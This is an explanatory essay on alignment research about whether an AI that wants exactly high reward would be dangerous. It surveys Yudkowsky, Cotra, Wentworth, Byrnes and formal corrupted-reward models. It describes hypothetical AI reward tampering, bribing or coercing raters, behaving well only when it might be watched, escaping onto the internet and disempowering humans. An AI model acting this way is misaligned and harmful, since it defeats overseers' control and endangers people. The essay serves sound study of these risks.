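# Why an AI that wants exactly high reward could still be dangerous

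## The claim and the ideas it uses

An artificial intelligence could come to want exactly what its training rewarded and still kill the people who trained it. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) included this in a long list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) to be fatal. His reasoning starts from the fact that a reward signal can be high for reasons unrelated to good work. A capable system that cares only about the signal would look for the surest way to keep it high, which may involve removing anyone able to lower it.

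Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* on the forum LessWrong on June 5, 2022, and in the preamble called it a "poorly organized list of individual rants". Other researchers still went through it point by point. For example, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team recorded where they agreed and disagreed with it in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*.

The claim is about what an AI with this goal would do, and it leaves open whether training would ever produce one. Yudkowsky thinks it probably would not. Someone can therefore accept the claim and still doubt that anyone will build such an AI, or reject the claim and still worry about such an AI for other reasons.

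### An assistant and a button

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does. The training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the system's internal numbers so that whatever preceded a high score becomes more likely. Suppose a company uses this method to train an office assistant that books travel, files expenses and writes reports. After each job, the person who asked for it looks over the outcome and presses a button if satisfied. A log records a 1 if they press the button and a 0 if they don't.

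The *reward signal* is the number the training process records in the log, whatever caused it. If a cat walks across the button, the log shows a 1, and training treats it like any other 1. The *reward function* is the rule or program meant to turn behaviour or outcomes into that number, here "press if the assistant did the job well". The *grader* is whoever or whatever does the scoring. In the example that is the user, but it could also be a program that tests the assistant's code, or a second AI model that imitates human ratings. An *episode* is the stretch of actions that share one reward. In the example, each job is one episode.

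The assistant needs two kinds of alignment to pursue what the company wants. *Outer alignment* is the match between what the training objective rewards and what the designers want. It fails if users press the button for reports that read well but contain invented figures. *Inner alignment* is the match between what the training objective rewards and what the trained system pursues. It can fail even when the button works perfectly. If the assistant earned most of its presses for long reports and came to pursue length, it would keep writing long reports for users who press only for short ones.

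"Want" and "pursue" are shorthand here and don't imply feelings. A *reward-seeker* is a system that represents its reward or its grader and chooses actions because it expects them to score well. An assistant that merely has good habits about expenses can collect thousands of presses without being a reward-seeker. Yudkowsky's case is a reward-seeker that has the signal as a *terminal* goal, which means it wants the signal for its own sake. A different system might want the signal only *instrumentally*, as a means to something else. It scores well so that its developers leave it alone, and keeps some other goal for later. Researchers call this kind of system a *schemer*. Alex Mallen uses a wider term, *fitness-seeker*, for any system that wants to score well, be reinforced or be deployed, which includes reward-seekers.

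Two further terms describe behavior rather than goals. *Reward hacking* means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, whether or not the system thinks about reward. The habit of inventing plausible figures counts, even in an assistant that doesn't know a button exists. *Reward tampering* means changing the process that produces the signal, or the inputs to that process, instead of doing the task, for example by taping the button down.

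Current chatbots learn first by imitating text, so how much of this applies to them depends on how much reinforcement learning has shaped them. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* argues that systems that choose actions by reinforcement learning or by search and planning tend to turn out ruthless, but that this warning doesn't cover today's language models because they still rely mostly on imitation.

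### Item 18 and its neighbours

The argument about reward is item 18 of the list. In the edition hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, he opens the item by denying that there is any reliable "Cartesian-sensory ground truth" about whether an output is aligned. "Cartesian" alludes to Descartes' picture of a mind that is separate from the world and knows it only through the senses. A training process is in much the same position, because the only information it receives is a number.

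The assistant's action changes the world. The user sees part of the change, judges it and presses the button, and the log records a 1. The designers care about the change in the world, but training uses only the log, and the assistant could replace any of the steps in between. It could show the user a false picture, bribe or pressure the user into pressing the button, or arrange for something other than the user to press it. The log would look identical in all of these cases.

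Yudkowsky then grants, for the sake of argument, that the system turns out perfectly inner-aligned on the signal, or learns a concept that corresponds exactly to "wanting states of the environment which result in a high reward signal being sent". Even so, he writes, "an AGI strongly optimizing on that signal will kill you", because the signal was never ground truth about alignment as the operators see it.

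Yudkowsky does not expect training to produce an AI that wants exactly high reward. In item 16 he argues that training hard on an exact objective does not create an internal copy of that objective which the system then carries into new conditions. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimized people for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of their genes through their own offspring and their relatives', but people do not explicitly pursue it. He calls this the only case we know about, and the evidence was indeed thin. In item 17 he adds that nobody has a general method for putting a chosen goal into a system, or for verifying that it is there, since a system that is pretending to have the goal can behave the same way as one that has it. In item 18 he sets these problems aside for the sake of argument and claims that even if training did instil one goal exactly, the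 reward signal, the result would still be lethal.

In item 19 he generalizes from reward to anything a training process can compute from a system's inputs. He argues that loss functions, sense data and rewards let designers target shallow functions of data, but that no known method uses them to point a system at particular things in the world. For example, he says, nobody knows a function of a webcam's picture that picks out only worlds where people outside the frame are safe. He thinks this is a fact about environments, so changing the optimizer wouldn't help. He also allows that a system's goals may come to refer to the outside world by accident, as human goals partly do.

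Item 20 is about the errors human raters make, which are regular enough to predict. The best model of how someone will rate an answer therefore includes that person's mistakes, and a system that learns the ratings faithfully learns those mistakes as part of the target. This can happen without anyone tampering with the button. For example, if hurried users check only the total on an expense claim, an assistant that has learned this will get genuine button presses from them for claims full of errors.

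### The four premises

Yudkowsky packs several steps into one "because". That the signal is not ground truth explains why a high signal need not mean good work. It does not yet explain why anybody dies. School examinations are imperfect measures too, and pupils who care only about marks mostly respond by studying. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The system wants exactly a high reward signal.
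2. The signal can be high without the intended result.
3. A capable optimizer can find such cases and reach them.
4. Securing them harms people.

Premise 1, the "even if" clause, is less exact than it looks. What the system is supposed to want became an issue in a long discussion that Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, started on his page of short posts, *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. Alex Turner, another researcher, asked there about an AI that copies itself to an outside server, after which the original lab blows up. The register that held the reward is gone and no algorithm is training the copy, so what would "high reward" now mean? Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, agreed that such cases are ambiguous. For a typical deployment, he said, the meaning is clear enough: the reward the episode would have received if the developers had picked it for training.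 He did not think the odd cases undermined the argument. They are awkward for it, though, because an AI seizing control of its own reward is hardly a typical deployment, and different readings of "reward" could lead to different conduct just there. (Turner has a more basic objection as well. In *Reward is not the optimization target* he denies that trained agents will primarily want reward in the first place.)

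The button example shows how premises 2 and 3 work together. Suppose careful, honest work gets a press 90 times in 100, since users sometimes fail to recognize good work. Work tailored to whatever users check gets 96, and controlling the button gets 100. The company prefers honest work, then tailored work, then control of the button, while a system that wants presses has the reverse preference. But a weak assistant, with no model of its users and no route to the button, can only do honest work, so wanting presses makes it diligent. The same goal leads to good or bad behaviour depending on which options the system can find. This is why "strongly" matters in Yudkowsky's sentence, and why it is hard to learn much about a strong reward-seeker from the good conduct of a weak one.

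Those figures leave out the risk of getting caught. If there is a one in ten chance that somebody notices the rigged button and sets the score to 0, rigging it yields an average score of 90, which is no better than honest work and worse than tailoring. A reward-seeker could respond by leaving the button alone, or by trying to reduce that risk towards zero. Premise 4 matters for the second response, because people are the ones who would notice and put the button back. In item 19, Yudkowsky describes the extreme version, a system that kills everyone before they know there is a fight, to "have control of your reward button forever after".

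This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals have similar reasons to gather resources and remove obstacles, so an AI could hurt people without hating them. MIRI's introduction to the list presents it as one of three sources of the danger. Applying it to reward requires an extra assumption, because "forever after" only appeals to a system that cares about the signal beyond the present episode. An assistant that cares about the button press for its current job, and about nothing later, has far less reason to seek permanent control of the button.

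### Fooling the grader and taking over the signal

Premise 2 can hold in two ways. The system may fool the grader into sending a high signal in good faith, or it may take over the signal so that the grader's opinion no longer affects it.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes a scenario in which an AI could get more reward either by playing to its raters' biases or by tampering with the reward itself. An imaginary company, Magma, uses human feedback to train a model named Alex on a wide range of tasks, such as writing software and novels. In her *Appendices* to the post, Cotra treats playing to biases as the milder route, one that people may not recognize as bad even when they are looking straight at it. Tampering is more extreme. For example, Alex might bribe a Magma employee to alter its reward, perhaps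 with ideas good enough to win the employee a promotion, or with help in embezzling from the company. Cotra calls this kind of action more speculative and is unsure how often Alex would try it in the lab. People would find it blatant and frightening. If they discovered it later, they might assign a large negative reward after the fact or start a bigger retraining project, and Alex would probably understand this in advance.

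That deterrent works only as well as developers can detect subversion. A later essay, *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, describes Cotra's story as a ratchet in which developers punish the subversion they catch and only the subversion they miss survives.

The two routes also call for different remedies. Graders are harder to fool if they have more time per answer or better tools for checking. Better grading doesn't help once the system has taken over the reward signal, because its reward no longer depends on the grader's verdict. Securing the reward process could help against a takeover, as could building a system that does not want the signal.

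Fooling the users and taking over the reward signal also connect differently to premise 4. An assistant that fools its users still needs them alive and pressing the button, and the direct result is bad expense claims throughout the company. Once the system controls the button, it no longer needs the users to produce the signal, and they can only interfere with it. Yudkowsky states in item 20 that perfectly maximizing the rewards human operators assign also kills the operators, but the path from exploiting a rater's blind spot to killing the rater is longer, and he does not lay it out there. The lethal conclusion is much easier to derive when the system takes over the signal.

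### Is maximizing reward the best case?

Nobody knows which goals training would give a very capable system. The "even if" in item 18 is a way to argue that the danger doesn't depend on which goals those are. One assumes the system has the goal that training most directly selects for, and argues that things go badly anyway.

Lauro Langosco spelled out this structure in the Shortform discussion. He wrote that "even if the AI just maximizes reward, it still takes over", and that if it maximizes some correlate of reward instead, people have even less control over what it does. He was responding to Ngo's complaint that Cotra had focused on the reward case and then simply said that the same dynamics apply in others. Cotra liked Langosco's formulation and went further. She considered reward maximization both a plausible case and the best case, provided the system is strategic at all and not a bag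 of heuristics.

Ngo strongly disagreed with the phrase "best case". He replied that a trained system could just learn human values, and he did not find that so implausible. Cotra then conceded that the phrase was oversimplified. She had meant that a system that comes to want reward has in a sense generalized "correctly" from its training, and that it would be luck if a system instead generalized incorrectly in a way that benefited people.

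Ngo's counterexample defeats the strong version of the argument. That version treats an AI that wants exactly high reward as the best case, and it covers all cases only if no other AI would be better. An AI with human values would be better. Still, hitting the training target exactly does not make a system safe, so developers need either a better target or training that misses the target in a fortunate way. Item 18 needs only this narrower point. Yudkowsky had already left some room for a fortunate miss in item 19, where he allowed that goals can become directed at the outside world by accident.

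Cotra had argued that training pushes against such a miss, so it may not be safe to count on one. If Alex starts with a benevolent goal such as empowering humans, acting on it straightforwardly earns less reward wherever raters prefer a flattering falsehood. Training then tends either to weaken the goal or to leave Alex behaving exactly as a reward-maximizer would throughout training. In the second case the benevolent goal survives, but training did not favour it over the many other goals that would have produced the same behaviour.

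Ngo suspected that the real disagreement was about how much selection pressure it takes before a system learns a goal only abstractly related to its training data. In the period when many easy changes would still make the system more successful, he thought it matters a good deal how easily the system can pick up a given goal from what it observes, and he noted that human goals lean heavily towards things people can observe directly. He also found reward a strange goal to scale up, because wanting reward is oddly self-referential, whereas "make money" has an intuitive meaning at the scale of the whole world. To Cotra, however, reward seemed about as directly accessible to a model as anything else, and she could easily imagine being an AI that asks how much reward an episode would get if it were sampled for training. She put the chance that a system ends up caring about some version of reward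 at roughly 50%.

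## Thought experiments about an agent that wants high reward

Suppose training produces a system that wants high ratings. Its behavior then depends on what it takes ratings to be, and several things could count. Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discussed some of them in a written dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Tyre could not make sense of item 20 on Yudkowsky's list, the claim that perfectly maximizing the rewards human operators assign would kill the operators. He accepted that raters make systematic mistakes and that a system trained on their ratings would do badly where they went wrong, but he did not see why this would kill anyone.

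Wentworth thought "bias" was a misleading word for the problem because it suggests that people's ratings are nearly right. He said an approximation would be good enough if it were roughly right everywhere, but in many situations people's ratings are far from what they want. In one of his milder examples, a visitor to a theme park might spend 95% of the day in queues, but the queues might make up only 30% of her memory of it, so she rates the day too highly that evening. He expected mild optimization of such ratings to produce a disappointing world, and the deadly cases to come from a system that optimizes them hard.

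### What "high reward" could refer to

Wentworth imagines an AI that understands the world through concepts and has a planning process that can target one of them. He guesses that the AI would acquire a concept of human happiness much like the human one, because that concept is useful for modeling people. It would also acquire a concept of the process that produces its ratings. He expects training to make the planning process target the ratings. Making people happy and getting a high rating mostly go together, but where they differ during training, an AI that pursues the rating scores better. If the raters knew everything, the two would not differ, but the ratings still would not determine which one the AI came to want.

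"The process that produces the ratings" is still ambiguous, and Wentworth described three things an AI might take it to mean.

It might mean the thumbs up or down that a hypothetical person would give after looking at a few snapshots of the world, taken at certain places and times. To maximize this, the AI makes those places look superb at those times and uses everything outside the snapshots as raw material. For the office assistant with the button, the snapshot is whatever the user sees on the screen, such as a confirmed booking. It doesn't matter whether the flight exists, because the verdict would be the same without it. No real person has to look at the snapshot either, since the judge is hypothetical.

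The AI might instead have the *physical raters* in mind. In Wentworth's example, the AI locks them into mechanical suits that make their fingers press the thumbs-up button forever. This time neither the AI's work nor the raters' opinions affect the rating, because the suit presses the button whatever the person inside thinks.

The concept might instead refer to the *database* that stores the ratings. The AI then takes over the software and fills the database with thumbs-up entries, which requires neither a rater nor any work worth rating. Wentworth considers this the luckier case, presumably because the AI could fill one database without doing anything to people. He adds that it might go on to cover the universe with such databases, depending on how the concept generalizes. An AI that wants as many entries as possible has no point at which to stop, unlike one that only wants a full table.

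In ordinary training all of these agree. They come apart only once a system has the power to produce one without the others.

The stories show clearly how an AI can get high reward without producing the intended result, but the deaths in them still depend on premise 4. The mechanical suits require raters who are alive, or at least whose fingers still work, and an AI that wants entries in a database has no reason to harm people who leave the database alone.

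### Why penalties in training might not help

Tyre recognized these as classic AI risk stories but objected that training would penalize such behaviour. If the developers tested the AI in a simulation and it forced simulated raters into suits, it would get a terrible score. An AI that still did this after training would have learned nothing from the penalty.

Wentworth replied by following the reasoning of an AI that has a detailed model of its own training. There are two groups of people in his example. The simulated people live in the test environment, where the AI can reach them. The real raters sit outside it, watch what happens and assign the score. During training the AI reasons as follows:

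1. It could put the simulated people in suits.
2. The real raters would then give it a bad rating.
3. So it leaves the simulated people alone.

It gets a good rating, and training reinforces the reasoning that led there. After deployment the real raters are within its reach, and it reasons again:

1. It could put the real raters in suits.
2. The real ratings would then be excellent.
3. So it puts them in suits.

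Both times, the AI does whatever leads to high ratings from the real raters. The developers meant the penalty to teach it that coercion is bad, but it learned that raters who are free to object will object to coercion. That is true, but it gives the AI no reason to leave them free. More penalties of the same kind don't fix this, since each is another case in which predicting the real raters led to higher reward.

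Wentworth stressed that the story requires little of the AI, which can care only about its rating for the present episode. Unlike a schemer, it needs no long-term planning and no intention to mislead. It leaves people alone during the test because that gets the best rating, and it coerces them after deployment because coercion then gets the best rating. It has no hidden second goal to protect. Someone who could read its reasoning might still notice the problem, since the AI refrains from coercion only because of how the raters would react, not because of the harm.

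Because the AI has a short horizon, coercion also has to pay off within the episode. The AI must know whether its situation is real or simulated. Wentworth points out that an AI with an accurate model of its training would at least consider that it might be in a simulation, because its training included one. It could still consider this after deployment, and if it suspects that the raters in front of it are simulated and the real ones are watching, it has a reason to behave.

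### Could an early aversion to harm survive?

Tyre doubted that training would leave the AI with only a desire for ratings. He argued that early in training the AI has no clear model of the rating process and learns piecemeal that particular things are good or bad. "Don't hurt the humans" seems much easier to learn than a theory of who assigns the scores and how, so the AI could learn it first. Once the AI understands the rating process, training may favour motives that track the ratings more exactly, but some of the early aversion to hurting humans might remain.

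Tyre suggested that an AI that understands its situation and already cares about not hurting people might imitate the raters' mistakes during training to stop training from changing that value. Once deployed, it would stop imitating them and pursue what it had wanted all along, some mixture of hacking its ratings and not hurting anyone. Tyre admitted that he had talked himself into a "bizarre scenario".

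He also noticed that his hope depends on the AI generalizing by the right amount. It has to learn from penalties for stabbing, shooting and freezing people that violating anyone's body is bad. If it generalizes too little, it might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives and then regard a birch-handled knife as a clever solution. Generalizing too far leads it to conclude that all the penalties were for things the raters disapproved of, which removes the protection.

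Wentworth answered by distinguishing built-in urges from planning. Training could give an AI an urge to avoid hurting people because that urge tended to produce good scores. But he made the rough claim that an AI is *generally* intelligent to the extent that it works by modelling the world and searching for plans. He suggested that humans are a poor guide because they are only just intelligent enough to have taken over the world and still rely on a mix of instincts. An AI that becomes very capable during training, and then trains for longer, should rely on urges less.

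He acknowledged that this depends on how the AI gets there. If the decisive jump comes after training, perhaps because someone finds a better way to prompt an existing system, the first dangerous AI may also be a jumble. Tyre added that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, seemed fairly general but was probably closer to a pile of overlapping rules of thumb than to a planner. Wentworth did not dispute this.

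So the reply answers only part of Tyre's objection. It explains why early aversions might matter less in a better planner. Tyre accepted that they might vanish in the limit of training, unless the AI lacked the computing power to do without them, but the reply doesn't show that real training gets near that limit. Even if an aversion survives, it has to be broad to offer much protection, because a planner with a list of forbidden acts looks for the best plan that avoids them.

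Tyre later found some encouragement in human evolution, which Yudkowsky had used as evidence that training on an objective does not instil it. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2024), he pointed out that people pursue status over decades and in settings their ancestors never saw, such as internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. Evolution apparently turned an abstract concept into a long-term goal. Critics replied that he had chosen the goal to fit the result, because "status" may just be a name for whatever people ended up seeking. Tyre later called the post badly written and restated a narrower claim, that evolution can instil at least some abstract goals. Status is close to a rating by other people, so the example also makes it easier to believe that training could instil a desire for ratings, which weakens the case for optimism.

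### A button that works like a drug

Tyre and Wentworth discuss an AI that comes to want ratings although nobody meant it to. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of brain-like AI, considers what would happen if developers gave an AI such a desire on purpose. He describes the method in detail and calls it "a terrible plan", but he wrote it up because he expects people to try it, because it might serve as one stage of a better plan, and because it helps clarify some disputes about alignment.

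His agent has three relevant parts. A *world model* predicts what would happen if the agent carried out a plan. A *value function*, which the agent learns from experience, estimates how good the plan is. The reward function scores what actually happens, and the agent adjusts its value function to match. The agent keeps learning this way throughout its life, as an animal does.

In one thought experiment, programmers connect the reward function to a physical button on a wall. After a few presses, the value function rates "someone presses the button" as very good, and the agent starts planning to make that happen. Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug, which a person wants more of after a few hits but not after just hearing that it exists. So the agent needs to experience some actual presses, not just read a description of the button. It also has to see the presses, perhaps on a video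 feed, so that it connects the reward with the button. The programmers should first let the agent learn a lot about the world, then turn off or weaken anything else it finds rewarding, such as curiosity. They should also keep their promises about when they will press the button, so that the agent trusts them.

An agent would not need millions of repetitions to learn to pursue a reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, needed that many rewards to become good at Go, but Byrnes does not think all reinforcement learning has to work that way. For example, someone who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can book a table, find out which buses are running during the roadworks, and go back.

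Byrnes usually regards inner alignment as hard, but he calls this case "easy mode". A button press is a conspicuous event that comes immediately before the reward, so the agent can easily come to want it. A desire to be helpful has no such obvious marker. He also assumes, for now, that security is good enough that the agent can't cheat.

A reader objected that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, so a clever agent might see its desire for the button as alien and remove it. Byrnes replied that addicts have other drives that compete with the drug, and that his recipe turns those drives off first. If the agent were slightly wrong about what it liked, and thought for example that it liked all red buttons, it would press another red button, get nothing from it and correct itself.

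Byrnes's claim is compatible with Turner's denial that trained agents will primarily want reward. Byrnes reads Turner as arguing against the view that an AGI will inevitably want the button pressed. Byrnes argues only that developers can make one that does if they follow his instructions. He also thinks Turner was mostly considering algorithms that reinforce actions directly, without the explicit planning that Byrnes's agent does.

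### Paying the agent, and losing the button

An agent that wants button presses will work for them. In Byrnes's example, the owner gives it a bank account with $100,000 and promises to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from it. After the withdrawal, he will spend a year checking for lawbreaking or other "funny business", which he alone defines, before he presses the button. If the agent isn't sure whether something counts, it should ask him in advance.

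The owner doesn't have to understand how the agent makes the money. He needs competent lawyers and accountants to check its work, and the year's delay gives the police, or an angry public, time to discover anything they missed. The agent doesn't care about his interests, but it behaves because he controls the only supply of what it wants.

This works only while the agent cannot get the button pressed another way, such as by manipulating the owner, stealing the button or kidnapping the owner's children. Byrnes concedes that an AI able to make a billion dollars by itself could probably do some of these things, and suggests readers can substitute a smaller job, such as making a successful app. The concession matters because the most valuable jobs require the same abilities as an escape.

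He expects the agent to take control once it can, but he is much less sure what it would do afterwards. It might force people to press the button over and over, or drug them so that they want to. It might be content to build a robot that presses the button, or it might build more buttons and connect them to itself. He thinks it would probably want to wipe out most or all humans if it could, so that they couldn't interfere, though it might prefer to "domesticate" them into a species of enthusiastic button pressers. In every version, the agent's goals conflict with humans having power, because people with power could destroy the button.

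Better security would delay this. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggested that developers could reward an AI with secret strings of numbers, which it would value for their own sake. Guards would keep the strings where they could quickly destroy them if the AI tried to seize them. Byrnes thinks something like this could still work with his kind of agent and would be slightly better than a button on a wall. Bostrom recognized that the AI might not trust people to keep rewarding it. If it thinks its owners may change their minds or fail to notice good work, waiting for the reward is also risky, so trying to seize the supply becomes more attractive.

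The developers could also hide the button. They would pause the agent after it sends an email, read and score the email, and restart the agent with the reward already delivered. The agent never sees anyone reach for a button, so sending a good email comes to feel satisfying, as food does to a hungry person. A reader suggested that such an agent might come to value the task itself, and would then protect that value even if it later found the button. Byrnes agrees that this would be better than wanting the button, but doubts that it would happen. The developers can reward only what they notice, so he expects the agent to value *seeming* to finish the task and to avoid getting *caught* misbehaving. It could still decide to copy itself onto the internet to gather money and power.

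### What the plan might be good for

The arrangement can be temporary if the agent finds something better in the meantime. Developers could ask it for a plan to align more powerful systems and press the button if they like the answer. Byrnes considers this "not a completely crazy idea", but sees two ways it could go wrong.

The agent might produce an alignment plan that persuades the developers but does not work. Such a plan is much harder to check than whether money is in the bank account, as the long-running disagreements between experts such as Yudkowsky and Christiano suggest. Developers could have one copy of the agent propose a plan and another attack it, then press the button for whichever made the better case. Byrnes finds this approach, known as debate, more interesting in this setting than he used to.

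The agent might also find it easier to take the button than to solve the problem. Debate does not help, because both debaters would gain from controlling the buttons and so have a reason to cooperate against the judge. Byrnes does not think the plan would work, because he expects the agent to find it easier to escape, for instance by talking someone into connecting it to the internet.

He is also uneasy about the ethics. Addicting a person to a drug and then withholding it until they obey would be cruel, and he expects brain-like AGI to have a fairly clear claim to consciousness. He doesn't know whether anyone could build an agent that enjoys the presses without suffering much when they stop.

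### The button and the wire behind it

The reward button produces an agent that wants someone to press the button, which is different from wanting the reward signal. In a reply to readers, Byrnes compares this to hunger, where a person wants food even though eating leads to reward in the brain.

He made the same distinction more concretely in the comments under another of his posts, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Suppose a wire runs from the button through the wall to the agent's reward channel. The agent could open the wall and short the wire to get the reward without a press. This is a form of *wireheading*, or stimulating one's own reward system directly. If the agent tried it once, its value function would update and it would want to do it again. But the agent uses its current value function, which it learned from button presses, to decide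 whether to try it. By that standard, shorting the wire is a bad plan, because it would wreck what the agent values most and also brainwash the agent into no longer caring about it.

People make similar decisions about drugs. In the main post, Byrnes observes that many people avoid highly addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brains would find the drugs very rewarding. Understanding exactly how a drug works does not make a person addicted to it. Some people with an alcohol problem take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own rewards to fit what they value.

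A reader of the post thought this depended too much on luck. A very stupid agent would be happy with videos of somebody pressing the button. A slightly cleverer one would care about real presses, which is what the developers want. But a still cleverer agent might realize that the button matters only because of the wire, and the wire only because of the agent's own reward circuit. The reader asked how developers would make an agent stop at the right level of "realness". The reader suspected that humans care about the real world because evolution made that concern innate, and that an agent which learned only from its own rewards would tend to end up caring about the wire.

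Byrnes reasonably answered that an agent that keeps learning would watch one of the videos, receive no reward, and conclude that it wasn't the real thing. This answer doesn't work for the wire, because shorting the wire does deliver the reward. The agent is protected only if it never tries. Byrnes thinks an agent could consistently avoid trying, even after much reflection, but he did not claim to know how to guarantee this or to have a reliable recipe for a safe reward function.

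The difference between wanting the button pressed and wanting the signal on the wire resembles the one between Wentworth's physical raters and his database. Byrnes's story may not illustrate Yudkowsky's item 18 literally, because Yudkowsky supposed an AI that wants the signal itself, while Byrnes's agent wants an event that normally causes it. Byrnes's agent may still try to disempower everyone, so an AI can be dangerous without having learned exactly the right concept of reward. But which of these events the AI comes to want could determine whether it needs anyone alive to press the button.

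### A possible route and its probability

A single consistent scenario can refute a claim that some safeguard must work. Wentworth described an AI that would respond to every one of Tyre's penalties, which seemed to protect against coercion, and still coerce people. Byrnes gave a similar counterexample to the idea that an AI has a lasting reason to serve its owner if it depends on him for reward.

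How likely such an AI is depends on assumptions both writers make. Wentworth states that his model assumes training will make the AI optimize for one of its own concepts. One reader of the dialogue found Turner's more optimistic arguments sensible for systems trained roughly as ChatGPT was, but unconvincing for brain-like AGI or systems that can find and absorb a lot of new information by themselves. Tyre was willing to call Wentworth's argument a good guess about superintelligence, but expected things to turn out strange in ways he had not predicted.

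Byrnes deliberately gives the desire for high reward to a type of agent that differs from today's chatbots. In April 2025, he thought that a language model's kindness usually didn't hide indifference, since the model takes most of its habits from human text. He also saw small but growing amounts of ruthless behaviour where reinforcement learning had contributed more. Researchers would need to measure how far that trend goes and test whether any ordinary training run produces the desire that Byrnes built in.

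## Formal models of agents that can control their own reward

Theorists can study a perfect reward-seeker without a trained system by stipulating that an agent maximizes its reward, specifying what its actions can affect, and working out its best plan. This approach assumes premise 1 and gives no evidence about what training produces. Its advantage is that theorists must write every assumption about the agent's options into the model, where critics can find it.

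### True reward and observed reward

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state and the agent chooses an action. The state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state, and the agent receives a reward for the state it reaches. People who use this model normally assume that the reward is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption and gives each state two numbers between 0 and 1. The *true reward* measures how well the state serves the designers. The *observed reward* is the reward signal the agent receives. A *corruption function*, which can differ from state to state, turns true reward into observed reward.

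In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The shower then has an observed reward of 1, although its true reward may be 0. In the kitchen, the sensor works and the two rewards agree. The same definition covers a boat-racing program that scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race, as well as an agent that hijacks the reward channel outright. The model represents only the difference between observed and true reward in each state, whatever its cause.

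Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's failure by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows exactly which world it is in. Their impossibility result applies to an agent that knows nothing about how its reward might go wrong. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then any strategy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst strategy.

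The proof pairs any world with a second one in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its total true rewards in the two worlds must then add up to the number of steps. If it earns 80 over 100 steps in one world, it earns 20 in the other. The robot might suspect that the shower's reward is corrupt and bake cakes instead, but it cannot rule out that the cake reward is the corrupt one and its owners want it in the shower.

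This is a weak result, as Everitt and colleagues recognize, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. Real designers know something about that connection, so Everitt and colleagues try again with helpful assumptions. They assume that designers have made some states safe from corruption, such as those in which the robot is back in the lab, and that only a limited number of the remaining states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that states with high true reward are common.

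The paper compares two agents under these assumptions. One maximizes observed reward, and the other maximizes true reward, using observed reward only as evidence about it. For both, the paper constructs a set of possible worlds in which the agent's average loss per step is 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states outside the safe set. With ten such states, the agent loses an average of 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. Two corrupt states are enough to cause this loss.

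The agent that maximizes observed reward predictably does badly, but the agent with the right goal also ends up in the shower. It can visit every state and record the reward reading, but it cannot tell which readings are false, so it settles wherever the reading is highest. Someone who saw only where the agent went could not tell whether it wanted the signal or what the signal was supposed to measure.

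Better evidence helps the agent with the right goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so the robot never gets evidence that the reward it observes in the shower is inflated. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask somebody whether showering is a good idea.

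For example, suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. If the agent is told in both states that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1, this must be true, since otherwise both states would be corrupt. An ordinary learner sees only the reward of the state it is in, so if it sees 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, it can rule out just one of the four possible combinations of true rewards. More generally, the agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than twice as many states as can be corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer.

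This works when the error depends on where the agent is, as with a broken sensor. It doesn't correct a mistake that a human evaluator makes about a state no matter where the agent is when it asks. It also helps only an agent that wants true reward. A system that wants the high reading for its own sake could learn from the person in the kitchen that the shower's reading is false, and still go back to the shower.

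### Which agents would use a delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an agent would do if it could choose its own observations. They placed a *delusion box* between the agent and the world. The box is a program that receives the world's output and determines what the agent observes. The agent rewrites this program as part of each action. At the start, the box passes everything on unchanged.

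The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected value. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what an agent would do if it were not limited by its intelligence. The four variants differ in what they value.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
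|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward, which arrives as part of its observations | Sets its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Feeds itself those observations when that is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Predictor | Correct predictions of its next observation | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeker | What it learns about its environment | Avoids constant use, since the box hides the world it wants to learn about |

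The reinforcement learner will use the box even if it is only fairly sure that the box exists. If it believes in the box with probability *P*, using it is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), where *r* is the agent's ordinary average reward and the second term assumes that it earns the maximum reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), if it hasn't already. This threshold is about 67% for an agent that ordinarily averages 0.5, and about 91% for one that averages 0.9. Higher ordinary reward raises the threshold, but it stays below 100% unless the agent already earns the maximum without the box.

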